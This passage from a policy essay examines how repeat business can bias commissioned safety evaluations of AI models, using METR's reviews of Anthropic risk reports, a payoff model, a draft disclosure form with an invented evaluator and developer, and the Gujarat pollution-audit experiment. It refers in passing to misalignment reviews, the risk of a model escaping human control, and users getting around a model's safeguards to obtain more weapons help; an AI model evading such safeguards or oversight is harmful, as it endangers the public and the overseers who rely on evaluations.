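METR's reviews of these reports are hard to classify as favourable or unfavourable. In its February report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). In May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that the report's evidence did not establish that.

Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the results were no longer very informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at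 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. METR also worried about the framing, because the question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR also objected more broadly that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully replacing researchers.

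Anthropic was expected to correct its account of the survey, so METR wrote an updated review alongside the original. The update graded five of Anthropic's main claims. METR agreed with four and was uncertain about one, but it found significant problems with the reasoning behind three of the five. It called none of these problems critical, but only because it had run its own tests and customers had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research.

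Suppose Anthropic had promised METR a bonus for a favourable review. METR could have claimed the money because it agreed with the conclusion, and Anthropic could have refused to pay because METR rejected the argument.

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the risk that a model would act against its developer's intentions. In November, METR returned to automated R&D. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by that date.

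One point at issue was the public report's claim that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it said was more likely too high than too low. But it also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A reader could therefore have quoted METR's November review accurately either to reassure or to warn.

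| METR's review | Evidence it used | Anthropic's power over publication | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, automated R&D | The report, non-public documents, METR's own tests and public experience | Could veto or redact, but did neither | Very low, but the report did not establish this |
| October 2026, misalignment | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Could veto or redact, but did neither | Low, with doubts about the method |
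| November 2026, automated R&D | The private version and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold |

The October verdict in the table follows the summary by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### How future work can replace a success fee

A developer that wants regular evaluations can usually decide each time whom to invite. Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the company has promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking outside review. The earlier formula for the cost of an unfavourable report treated future work as a single sum, but each invitation can also lead to others.

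Suppose a developer commissions an evaluation every six months, and each round is worth *a* to the evaluator, counting both its fee and the value of its access. The evaluator's payoff is

Payoff = a + d × r × W

where r is the chance that the developer invites it back, and W is the value of being invited, including any later rounds that may follow. The factor d is slightly less than 1, because money six months away is worth less than money today.

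As before, this chance is p after a welcome finding and q after an unwelcome one. For an evaluator that always reports welcome findings, W = a + d × p × W, which gives

W = a / (1 − d × p)

A single unwelcome finding then has an expected cost of d × (p − q) × W.

As an invented example, suppose the evaluator earns a flat fee of $1 million per round and values its access at another $1.9 million, so *a* is $2.9 million. If *d* is 0.95 and *p* is 90%, *W* is $2.9 million divided by 0.145, or $20 million. The next round is six months away, so an invitation to it is worth $19 million today, after discounting by *d*. Suppose also that an unwelcome finding cuts the chance of an invitation to 10%.

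| Finding | Value of this round | Chance of being invited back | Expected value of later rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome | $2.9 million | 90% | $17.1 million | $20.0 million |
| Unwelcome | $2.9 million | 10% | $1.9 million | $4.8 million |

The unwelcome finding costs the evaluator an expected $15.2 million, the same amount that the bank in the earlier example, with its $19 million success fee, stood to lose by objecting to a deal. Yet the evaluator could truthfully state that no part of its fee depended on its findings.

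Most of this pressure comes from repetition. If there could be only one more round, the expected cost would be about $2.2 million.

The cost also depends on what other work the evaluator could do. If that work replaced half the value of each lost round, the cost would fall to $7.6 million. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes on the forum LessWrong that losing official relationships with developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat" to Redwood. An organisation that exists to test unreleased models would lose much more.

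The 80-point fall is again the least certain assumption. If the chance of an invitation fell only to 85%, the expected cost would be $950,000. METR's history with Anthropic is some evidence for this milder case. It began with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Opus 4.6. The work continued after the critical review in May.

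But in all three reviews in the earlier table, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. The reviews show how Anthropic responds to an evaluator that criticizes its reasoning, but not how it would respond to one that thought the risk was high and wanted it to withdraw a model, which would cost the company far more.

### How an evaluator could soften its work

A bank that wants to please its client eventually has to write that the price is fair, while an evaluator can please a developer through many smaller decisions. In the example, if each significant criticism lowers the chance of another invitation by two percentage points, leaving one out is worth $380,000 to the evaluator. The evaluator could omit it without changing the overall conclusion, and might sincerely believe that omitting it improved the report.

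The two sides make some of these decisions before the work starts, when they agree on its scope. METR's May review did not cover the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz finds it odd that the August report left cyber risks out of its core threat models. An evaluator that agrees to review only the developer's argument may do careful work and still miss a risk that the argument leaves out.

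Delay can help a developer too. METR published its November review 113 days after July 15, the date to which its findings applied. It had a good reason to wait, because it was examining internal data. But a developer that issues a new report every three to six months may have moved on to other models by then. An evaluator under pressure could keep every criticism in its report but publish too late for the criticisms to matter. A bank can't delay its opinion in this way, because the board needs it before approving the deal.

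The choice of tests gives an evaluator more room to soften its findings. Anthropic designed the staff survey itself, but an evaluator could also write a question whose lowest answer covers everything from 0% to 50%. Or it could put less effort into drawing out what a model can do, for instance by setting a low token limit. This may be the hardest kind of softening to detect, because a report can't list the tasks that the model would have completed if the evaluator had worked for another month.

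The developer can comment on a draft of the evaluation. For the May review, METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14, and finished both the original and updated versions on April 27. These exchanges let a developer correct mistakes, but they also give it time to argue that a "significant" issue is minor. METR handled this well by publishing both versions and recommending the original. The original summary lists a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence, while the updated one lists none.

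Jurkovic and colleagues also made small changes after hearing from Anthropic. They said none of their conclusions had changed, which readers could not have known from the final text alone.

The developer may then redact the report or veto its publication. In the separate assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, METR had to leave out most of its best evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the May review, but it let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared. If an evaluator lacks that permission, a developer could block a whole report without anyone outside knowing.

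### Evaluations that come close to pass or fail

Some evaluations seem to have a single outcome. In a threshold finding, the evaluator decides whether a model has reached a specified level. A release gate makes the launch depend on that decision, and an evaluator either issues or refuses a certificate. If a developer promised a bonus for a pass, it would work much like a success fee, and a ban like Australia's could cover it with little change.

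Certification is the closest match, because a certificate has a date and can be named in a contract. The prospect of future work could also put the most pressure on the evaluator here. A developer that loses a launch has more reason to drop the evaluator than one that has to rewrite a paragraph, so the gap between p and q would probably be wider.

Threshold findings are less clear-cut in practice. METR thought it "plausible" that the July models had crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the later assessment of Anthropic's research alongside the company's policy and wrote more confidently that "it looks like" Anthropic had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A contract could hardly make payment depend on such tentative judgments.

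The developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between its last two risk reports. It may have had good reasons, since a threshold that seemed precise when written can turn out to be vague once a model approaches it. But neither side of a merger can redefine the closing on its own while the bank prepares its opinion.

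Even a clear finding may not decide whether the developer releases the model. Anthropic's scaling policy sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized its third version for dropping unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A developer can also add safeguards before anyone establishes that the model needs them, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If a law required developers to hold back any model that failed a test, the evaluator's position would be much closer to that of a bank giving an opinion on a pending deal.

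### Who can act on an evaluation or check it

Shareholders who learn about a bank's conflict can vote against the deal, but nobody outside an AI developer has a comparable vote on its models. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so. Customers can stop buying a model, and officials can intervene if the law lets them, but there is no vote for a court to postpone until the developer discloses its evaluator's interests. A developer also has less to lose by omitting those interests, because it has no equivalent of the legal protection that a Delaware board gets from a shareholder vote and can lose by omitting a banker's conflict.

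Markets also provide a partial check on banks. A company's shares have a price before the offer, and another buyer may bid more. Shaffer could compare banks' valuations with what happened to companies after their deals collapsed. No market prices the risk that a model will escape human control. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that developers' claims about this risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure it.

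Waiting to see what happens won't show whether the evaluator was right either if the harm is rare. Suppose an evaluator says that a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when the true figure is 1%. There is still a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one, so the evaluator will probably look right despite understating the risk tenfold. Fear for its reputation would do little to keep it honest about such risks. Claims about what a model can do are easier to check, at least after release, when other people can test it.

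The two kinds of expert can also harm different people. In the Rural/Metro case, a known group of shareholders lost money, and a court calculated their loss at $4.17 a share. A misleading evaluation could contribute to harm to people who have never used the model or heard of the evaluator. They have no contract with either company and may have no practical way to sue. They also get less in return for the risk. Cotra observes that scientists outside the industry could suffer from a catastrophic loss of control but stand to gain much less from faster progress than developers' employees do. The public therefore has a stronger claim to disclosure than shareholders do, but fewer ways to enforce it.

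The evidence behind an evaluation may also be secret, whereas shareholders can inspect a bank's full report. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", not as an accusation, for turning private information into a public conclusion that rests on unstated facts. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can recognize "overly-friendly evaluators" by their work.

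Evaluators must then decide how to treat information that a developer withholds. Buck explains that if evaluators publish their best guess, a developer hiding something bad is better off staying silent. If they assume the worst, developers have a reason to be open, but the assessment may be wrong and easy to dismiss. The ratings project AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a poor security score because it had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible as a result. Shareholders in a merger can sometimes avoid this problem by asking a court to order disclosure.

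### Banks also want repeat business

Banks and evaluators are more alike in hoping for future work, but a bank often hopes to get it from someone other than its current client. A company that sells itself may disappear as a client, so its bank has more reason to please the buyer, or managers and investment firms that will do other deals. RBC, for example, sought lending work from the bidders for Rural/Metro while it was supposed to be getting the company a good price. An evaluator's next invitation usually comes from the developer it has just assessed.

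Auditors may be a closer match in this respect. A commenter on Buck's post says that Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while Enron was committing fraud, stayed quiet because it could not afford to lose such a large client. This simplifies a complicated scandal, but the pressure to keep a client does not depend on a success fee.

A rule modelled on Rule 5150 would leave the same gap for evaluators that Rule 5150 leaves for banks. The evaluator in the example could disclose its past work for the developer without mentioning the invitation it hopes for, which is worth $19 million.

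## A disclosure rule for commissioned evaluations, item by item

A disclosure rule for AI evaluations has to cover more than success fees, because an evaluator with no success fee can still lose heavily by reporting an unwelcome finding. FINRA's Rule 5150 and the SEC's Item 1015 are useful starting points because they also cover past business, the choice of adviser and the limits on the adviser's work.

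### What carries over from the deal rules

The table pairs each requirement in the two rules with the nearest question about an AI evaluation. The pairings are inferences, since the SEC and FINRA wrote their rules for company deals.

| Rule | Requirement in a deal | Nearest question for an AI evaluation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5150(a)(1) | Whether the bank advised a party, and whether its pay depends on the closing | Does any of the evaluator's pay depend on its findings or on the model's release? | Changed |
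| 5150(a)(2) | Other significant payments that depend on the closing | Would the evaluator, its owners or its staff gain from a release in any other way? | Changed |
| 5150(a)(3) | Paid relationships with any party, past or mutually planned | What has the developer paid the evaluator, and what further work have they discussed? | Changed |
| 5150(a)(4) | Whether the bank verified the company's information | Which results did the evaluator produce or check, and which did it take from the developer? | Changed |
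| 5150(a)(5) | Whether a fairness committee approved the opinion | Did a review committee approve the report? | Unchanged |
| 5150(a)(6) | Whether the opinion covers insiders' pay | None | Dropped |
| 5150(b) | Written procedures for approving opinions | Does the evaluator publish its procedures for reviewing reports and handling conflicts? | Changed |
| 1015(a) | Whether the company received any outside report on the deal | Which outside evaluations of this model did the developer commission? | Changed |
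| 1015(b)(1) and (2) | The adviser's identity and qualifications | Who are the evaluator and the people who led the work, and what are their qualifications? | Changed |
| 1015(b)(3) | How the company selected the adviser | How did the developer select the evaluator? | Unchanged |
| 1015(b)(4) | Relationships with the company, and the pay from them | What has the developer paid the evaluator? | Unchanged |
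| 1015(b)(5) | Whether the company or the adviser set the price | Who set the threshold for the finding? | Changed |
| 1015(b)(6) | Procedures, findings, reasons, instructions and limits | The same | Unchanged |
| 1015(c) | Shareholders' right to inspect the full report | Who can read the unredacted report? | Changed |

Most evaluators would probably answer "no" to the question about success fees, given the payment policies of OpenAI, Apollo and METR. The question is worth keeping because it is quick to answer and would reveal a bonus that depended on a model's release. But if nearly every evaluator gives the same answer, that answer can't help readers distinguish evaluators that rely heavily on a developer from those that barely do.

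Copying the rest of Rule 5150 word for word would not fill the gap, because it doesn't require disclosure of amounts or of work the evaluator only hopes to get. An evaluator could also argue that free tokens were not compensation.

Item 1015 carries over better, starting with its requirement to disclose the method of selection. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* says that safety claims about AI "rely entirely on" the companies' own evaluations or on "company-selected vendors". This overlooks government testing, but developers do choose most of their outside evaluators, and readers would want to know how. The requirements to disclose past pay, instructions and limits on the work also need almost no rewording.

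Two less prominent parts of Item 1015 are also useful. According to FindLaw's text, a company in a going-private deal must state whether it has received any outside report materially related to the deal. A company with one flattering valuation and one unflattering one therefore can't mention only the first. The second part concerns who set the price. An AI evaluation has no price, but someone decides what counts as dangerous. A finding that a model stayed below a threshold means less if the developer set that threshold recently.

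Other items need more work. An instruction to Item 1015 requires companies to describe the adviser's firm, not the employees who prepared the report. That would suit a small nonprofit, but a reader of an Accenture evaluation would learn about a huge consulting firm and nothing about the few people who tested the model. The draft's verification item draws on NASD's abandoned 2006 proposal and would require disclosure of what the evaluator accepted without checking.

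### What the draft adds

The next group of questions is mostly unnecessary for deals, because a bank doesn't need its client's permission to use a product that only the client can supply, and the client can't redact large parts of the opinion before shareholders see it.

| Subject | What the statement must give | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| In-kind support | The type and approximate value of free tokens, equipment and office space | METR takes no fees from developers but uses their tokens |
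| Share of income | The developer's share of the evaluator's income, with and without in-kind support | A fee that is trivial to Accenture could keep a small evaluator in business |
| Future access | When access ends, who can end it early and what further work the two have discussed | An evaluator of unreleased models can't buy access elsewhere |
| Jobs | Recent jobs at the developer and any talks about future ones, with each person's role in the evaluation | METR's assessment of Anthropic involved someone in job talks with the company |
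| Changes and redactions | What the developer removed or asked to change, and whether the conclusions depend on it | Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence |
| Ended or unpublished work | Every outside evaluation of the model that stopped early or stayed private | Companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report could leave quietly |
| Choice of tests | Which tests each side chose | Anthropic's staff survey grouped every answer below 50% together |

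Tokens are hard to value when the model is not on sale. The evaluator could use the price of the developer's most expensive public model and say so. The estimate would be rough, but readers only need to know whether the support is worth $20,000 or $2 million.

METR has already tried several ways to describe redactions, including the table in its assessment of Anthropic's research. The METR summary of the Frontier Risk Report states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR "did not review the appropriateness" of leaving that evidence out. This statement is helpful because readers might otherwise take an evaluator's silence as approval. The draft calls for disclosure of whether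 the developer removed anything, whether the conclusions depend on it, and whether the evaluator thinks the removal was justified.

The draft would also require the evaluator to report conflicts it believes it has dealt with, and how it dealt with them. METR's promise doesn't cover such conflicts.

### When the duty applies and what it covers

A bank's duty under Rule 5150 depends on whether shareholders will see its opinion. For AI, the duty could begin when either side offers an evaluation to the public, a regulator, a customer or an investor as evidence about a model's safety. It should not depend on whether anyone calls the work "independent" or an "audit", because a developer could then avoid the duty by calling the work a research partnership. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law as a warning. The law required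 audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

If the duty to disclose an evaluation applied only once the developer used it, the rule would miss any evaluation the developer withholds. Whenever a developer releases a model or publishes a risk report, it should therefore list every outside evaluation it commissioned for that release or report, including those that ended early. One line for each would be enough.

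Contracts can also restrict disclosure, as Epoch's did with FrontierMath. FINRA lets a bank's duty of confidentiality override disclosure, but the draft bars developers from enforcing any term that would prevent an evaluator from completing the statement. Only a law could impose that on an unwilling developer. Under a voluntary standard, evaluators would have to refuse to sign such terms, which is easier for METR than for an evaluator with two months of funding left.

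The evaluator and developer should draft the statement before the work starts and complete it when they publish. Outside contributors could then see who is paying before they hand over their work, and both sides could still drop a term they would be embarrassed to disclose.

#### Amounts

The statement should give approximate amounts. Rule 5150 doesn't require them, but the SEC does in a rule reproduced in LegalFix's *(Item 1005) Past contacts, transactions, negotiations and agreements*. Under that rule, a party filing deal documents, such as a buyer, must give the nature and approximate dollar amount of its transactions over the past two years with the company that is the subject of the deal, if together they exceed 1% of that company's revenue. The rule doesn't cover banks' fees, but it shows that approximate amounts and a minimum size can work in a disclosure form.

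For evaluators, the minimum could be 1% of annual income or $100,000, whichever is lower. An evaluator with an income of $8 million would then report dealings above $80,000. The fixed sum is for large firms. Under a 1% test alone, a consulting firm with $50 billion in revenue could leave out $500 million of business with the developer.

#### The look-back period

Rule 5150 covers the past two years, and the disclosure policy of the journal PNAS covers the past four. Two years seems long enough for payments, because an older fee is weak evidence that the evaluator needs the developer now. Four years would be better for past jobs at the developer, since former employees may keep friends and loyalties there for longer. Anyone who still holds shares in the developer should disclose them however long ago they left.

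The draft also covers any future work or job the two sides have discussed, even without definite plans. If someone on the project accepts a job at the developer within six months of publication, the evaluator should update the statement. Otherwise the two sides could avoid disclosure by waiting to discuss the job until the report was out.

### Who signs, publishes and checks the statement

Both organisations should sign, each for the facts it knows. The evaluator knows its income and staff, while only the developer knows which other evaluators it approached and which evaluations it ended. Berger and colleagues' research on mergers gives some support for this division, since disclosure improved when FINRA added its rule for banks to the SEC's rule for companies. A developer's signature might also have legal weight in California, because of SB 53's rule against false statements.

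The statement should go at the front of the evaluation, because many people read only the summary of a long technical report. The developer should also link to the statement wherever it cites the result. METR already puts its redaction notice above its executive summary, and it kept the notice when it published the Frontier Risk Report's summary separately on Substack.

Choosing someone to check the statements is harder. The AI Evaluator Forum wrote AEF-1 and has relevant expertise, but Transluce's *Governance* page says Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and Transluce now works inside OpenAI. The Forum's members would be checking one another and, in some cases, themselves. The European AI Office is a better candidate because it already receives some evaluators' reports under the Code of Practice, but it would also need the contracts.

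The AI Office would need to check only some of the statements. If it compared a random tenth of them with the contracts and payment records, an evaluator that issued ten false statements would have about a 65% chance of having at least one checked.

### A completed statement

Suppose Alderbrook, an invented nonprofit with an annual cash income of $8 million, tests whether a model from Quillon, an invented developer, could give someone substantial help in making a biological weapon. Quillon announces that Alderbrook "independently evaluated" the model and found no evidence that it could. The completed statement might look like this.

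| Subject | Answer | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Quillon asked three evaluators for plans. They proposed four, eight and nine weeks of work, and Quillon chose Alderbrook's four-week plan. | Quillon |
| Pay for this work | A flat fee of $600,000. No pay depends on the findings or the release. | Both |
| Pay over two years | $2.0 million, including this fee | Both |
| In-kind support | In the past year, tokens worth $1.6 million and office space worth $200,000 | Both |
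| Share of income | In the past year, 15% of cash income, or 31% with in-kind support | Alderbrook |
| Future access | Access ends 30 days after publication. The two are discussing another evaluation worth about $900,000. | Both |
| Jobs | One of the six people on the project left Quillon 14 months ago. Another, who wrote test software but did not interpret the results, is discussing a job there. | Alderbrook |
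| Threshold and tests | Quillon set the threshold and chose six of the nine tests. Alderbrook chose three. | Both |
| Limits | Twenty working days, 10 million tokens per attempt, and no access to a version without safeguards | Both |
| Verification | Alderbrook ran five tests and took the other four scores from Quillon. | Alderbrook |
| Internal review | Two Alderbrook staff from outside the project approved the report. | Alderbrook |
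| Changes to the draft | Quillon requested 14 changes and Alderbrook made nine. One replaced "we cannot rule out substantial help" with "we found no evidence of substantial help". | Both |
| Redactions | Quillon removed two passages. One was important to the conclusion. Alderbrook thinks both removals were justified. | Both |
| Other evaluations | Quillon commissioned seven outside evaluations of this model. Five are public, one is private, and one ended when Quillon withdrew access. | Quillon |
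| Earlier findings (optional) | Last year Alderbrook found that another Quillon model had reached the threshold. Quillon has hired it twice since then. | Alderbrook |

A literal copy of Rule 5150 would have produced only a few sentences of disclosure, which nearly any experienced evaluator could sign. Alderbrook would have stated that its pay was not contingent, that it had done other paid work for Quillon, that it had verified some of Quillon's information and that a committee had approved the report.

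The full statement shows that the finding is weaker than it sounds, even if everyone at Alderbrook is honest. The tests were short, the token limit was low and the safeguards were on. Someone who got around the safeguards might have received much more help from the model. Alderbrook also never checked four of the nine scores.

The change in wording matters too. Both versions could accurately describe the same results, but "we found no evidence" is more reassuring than "we cannot rule out". If the disclosure had said only that the evaluation was independent, nobody outside the two organisations would have known that the first version existed.

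Readers can also estimate how much Alderbrook depends on Quillon. Quillon provides 30% of Alderbrook's income if free tokens and office space are included, and 15% if only cash fees are counted. The next contract is worth more than this one. If an unwelcome finding would reduce Alderbrook's chance of winning it by 30 percentage points, the expected cost to Alderbrook is $270,000, or 45% of the current fee. This estimate excludes any work after the next contract, so the true cost could be higher.

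Some of the answers should make readers trust Alderbrook more. It has reported bad news about a Quillon model before, and Quillon kept hiring it, which suggests that the 30-point figure is too pessimistic. An evaluator with a good record would benefit from a form that lets it disclose that record. Quillon's list of evaluations also gives a journalist or a regulator reason to ask what happened in the two that nobody can read.

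### Objections to the draft

#### The burden on small evaluators

A long form would be easier for Accenture than for an academic lab with three staff. AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, by Bak-Coleman's count. Alderbrook's statement would fit on a page or two, and Alderbrook could reuse its answers about income and in-kind support for the rest of the year.

If the first statement took 20 hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $2,000, which is about 0.3% of Alderbrook's fee but 10% of a $20,000 fee. Evaluators that receive less than $50,000 a year in money and in-kind support from a developer could therefore use a shorter form covering selection, limits, job talks, changes and redactions. They should not be fully exempt, because a little-known evaluator may be the easiest to drop after a critical report.

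ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government website, takes a similar view of the wider problem. It acknowledges that disclosure norms will vary because companies, governments, academics and outside evaluators have different interests, but seeks principles that apply to all of them.

#### Confidentiality

Evaluators also keep some information confidential. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", and says it applies them to its funding and its relationships with AI labs as well as to model access. A developer might also worry that publishing the fee would weaken its position in its next negotiation.

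The draft separates the terms of the work from the evidence. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is a good reason to keep a training method secret, but disclosing that an evaluator was paid $600,000 or that one of its staff had a job interview would not help anyone build a better model. Rounding the figures would address most of the concern about negotiations.

METR found that it could not always describe clearly what Anthropic had redacted without revealing some of the sensitive information. When this happens, an evaluator should say that it has left out one item completely and whether its conclusion depends on that item. The full answer could go to whoever checks the statements and to the developer's board, which evaluators should be able to contact without interference, according to the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. This would also suit Apollo Research, which tries to share sensitive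 information with as few people as practical.

Disclosing job talks could compromise a team member's privacy, because colleagues could easily guess who on a six-person team was looking for work even if the statement gave no name. Someone who doesn't want to disclose the talks could leave the project before influencing the results, and the evaluator could then report only that a team member had left because of a conflict.

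#### Readers who can't weigh the answers

Disclosure left the estimators worse off in the coin-jar experiment, which is a serious warning for any disclosure rule. Most people who read about Alderbrook's evaluation would not know whether 31% is a lot, or how much to discount a safety finding because of it.

The main users would be regulators, insurers, large customers, journalists and rival evaluators, who see many evaluations and could compare the answers on a standard form. A customer who has seen ten statements will notice if one evaluator gets 20 days when the others usually get 60. Limits on the work are also easier to interpret than payment, because they affect what the evaluator could have found, whereas payment may affect what it wanted to say.

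Evaluators might still feel freer to please a developer once they have disclosed their ties to it, and the draft can't prevent that. However, Sah and Loewenstein found that people decline some conflicts when they would have to disclose them, which suggests disclosure could also have the opposite effect. Researchers could test the form by showing readers the same safety finding from a strong or a weak evaluation, accompanied by a bare claim of independence, a literal copy of Rule 5150 or the full statement. If readers of the full statement were no better than the other readers at telling the strong evaluation from the weak one, the form should be rewritten or dropped.

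#### Disclosure in place of independence

A developer might treat a completed disclosure form as permission to keep the arrangements it describes. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Disclosure already protects directors in Delaware once shareholders have cast an informed vote.

The draft should therefore give neither organisation any legal protection beyond the ordinary benefit of having told the truth. It should also forbid them to call an evaluation "independent" if the evaluator's pay depends on its findings or on the release, if the developer controls the evaluator, or if the developer can rewrite the conclusions. They could still publish such an evaluation with a statement attached, and it might be useful.

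Alderbrook would pass all three tests if it was free to reject the wording Quillon proposed. It would still depend on Quillon, which chose it from three candidates, partly supported it with free tokens, and could decline to invite it back. The statement would tell readers about this dependence but would not reduce it.

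## Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

Even if Alderbrook and Quillon fully disclosed their ties, Quillon would still choose who evaluated its next model. In the earlier formula, V × (p − q), an unwelcome finding is costly because it lowers the evaluator's chance of future work from p to q. If someone other than the developer assigns the work, then in theory p equals q and the cost is zero. Economists have tested a version of this idea on factories in western India.

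### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to get a yearly audit from an outside firm, which measures their air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors. The regulator certified each audit team, could decertify those that cheated, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

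Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different arrangement for two years. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed a private audit. They randomly chose about half of these plants and randomly assigned an auditor to each. The auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings (back-checks). In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors earning 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earning 35,000.

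At plants under the old rules, auditors reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles as above the legal limit, while back-checks found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come just from better auditors joining the new scheme.

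About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at comparison plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, describes this as a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. The published article makes a more limited claim, because the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty comparison plants also account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

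Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

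Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so we cannot tell from the experiment which mattered most. The auditors' readings rose sharply when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped, but that comparison was not randomized. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another, because an auditor whose work was not checked could invent the readings and keep the higher fee, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned.

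Gujarat later adopted only part of the package. In 2015 the state began assigning auditors at random for a fixed fee, but in 2019 it still had no on-site back-checks, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the study. Nobody has shown that the reduced version works as well, and the researchers' own argument gives reason to doubt it. Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, where factories certify themselves and there were no outside audits to reform, considered similar changes but made none.

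### How far the result carries over to AI

The United States is closer to Odisha than to Gujarat in this respect, because neither California nor New York requires developers to use outside evaluators. A Gujarat factory that refused its assigned auditor risked closure, although around 30% of the plants in the study failed to file a report in a given year. An American developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could decline to take part.

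Back-checks would also be harder. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. A second AI evaluator could repeat a hacking test if it had the same model, time and token limit. But it could not check a judgement that the risk of losing control of a model is "low" by repeating a measurement. Bonuses for accuracy have the same limitation, since they could reward correct predictions about a model's abilities but not about rare catastrophes.

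There are also far fewer AI evaluations to check. In Gujarat, each pollution audit team could handle up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20% chance of a back-check, a team with 15 plants would have a 96% chance of at least one. At the same rate, an AI evaluator with three assignments a year would have only a 49% chance. Raising that to 96% would require a back-check rate of about two thirds.

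Even so, the Gujarat experiment gives stronger evidence for changing who hires the auditor than the research on fairness opinions gives for disclosure. It measured what the auditors reported, what was true and what the factories did next, and all three improved.

### A fund that developers pay into

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund for AI similar to Gujarat's central pool. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society, partly to avoid antitrust problems when competitors pool their money.

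The proposal would also rotate evaluators between companies after a set period, give them a protected way to report interference, and penalize companies that retaliate. These safeguards matter because even an evaluator paid generously by the fund could depend on the developer for access.

The fund could also commission longer evaluations. Quillon chose Alderbrook's four-week plan over plans of eight and nine weeks. If an eight-week evaluation cost twice as much as the four-week one, the fund would pay about $1.2 million, which it could easily afford if five companies contributed at least $10 million each. The fund could refuse to pay for testing a model with its safeguards on if the question was what the model could do without them.

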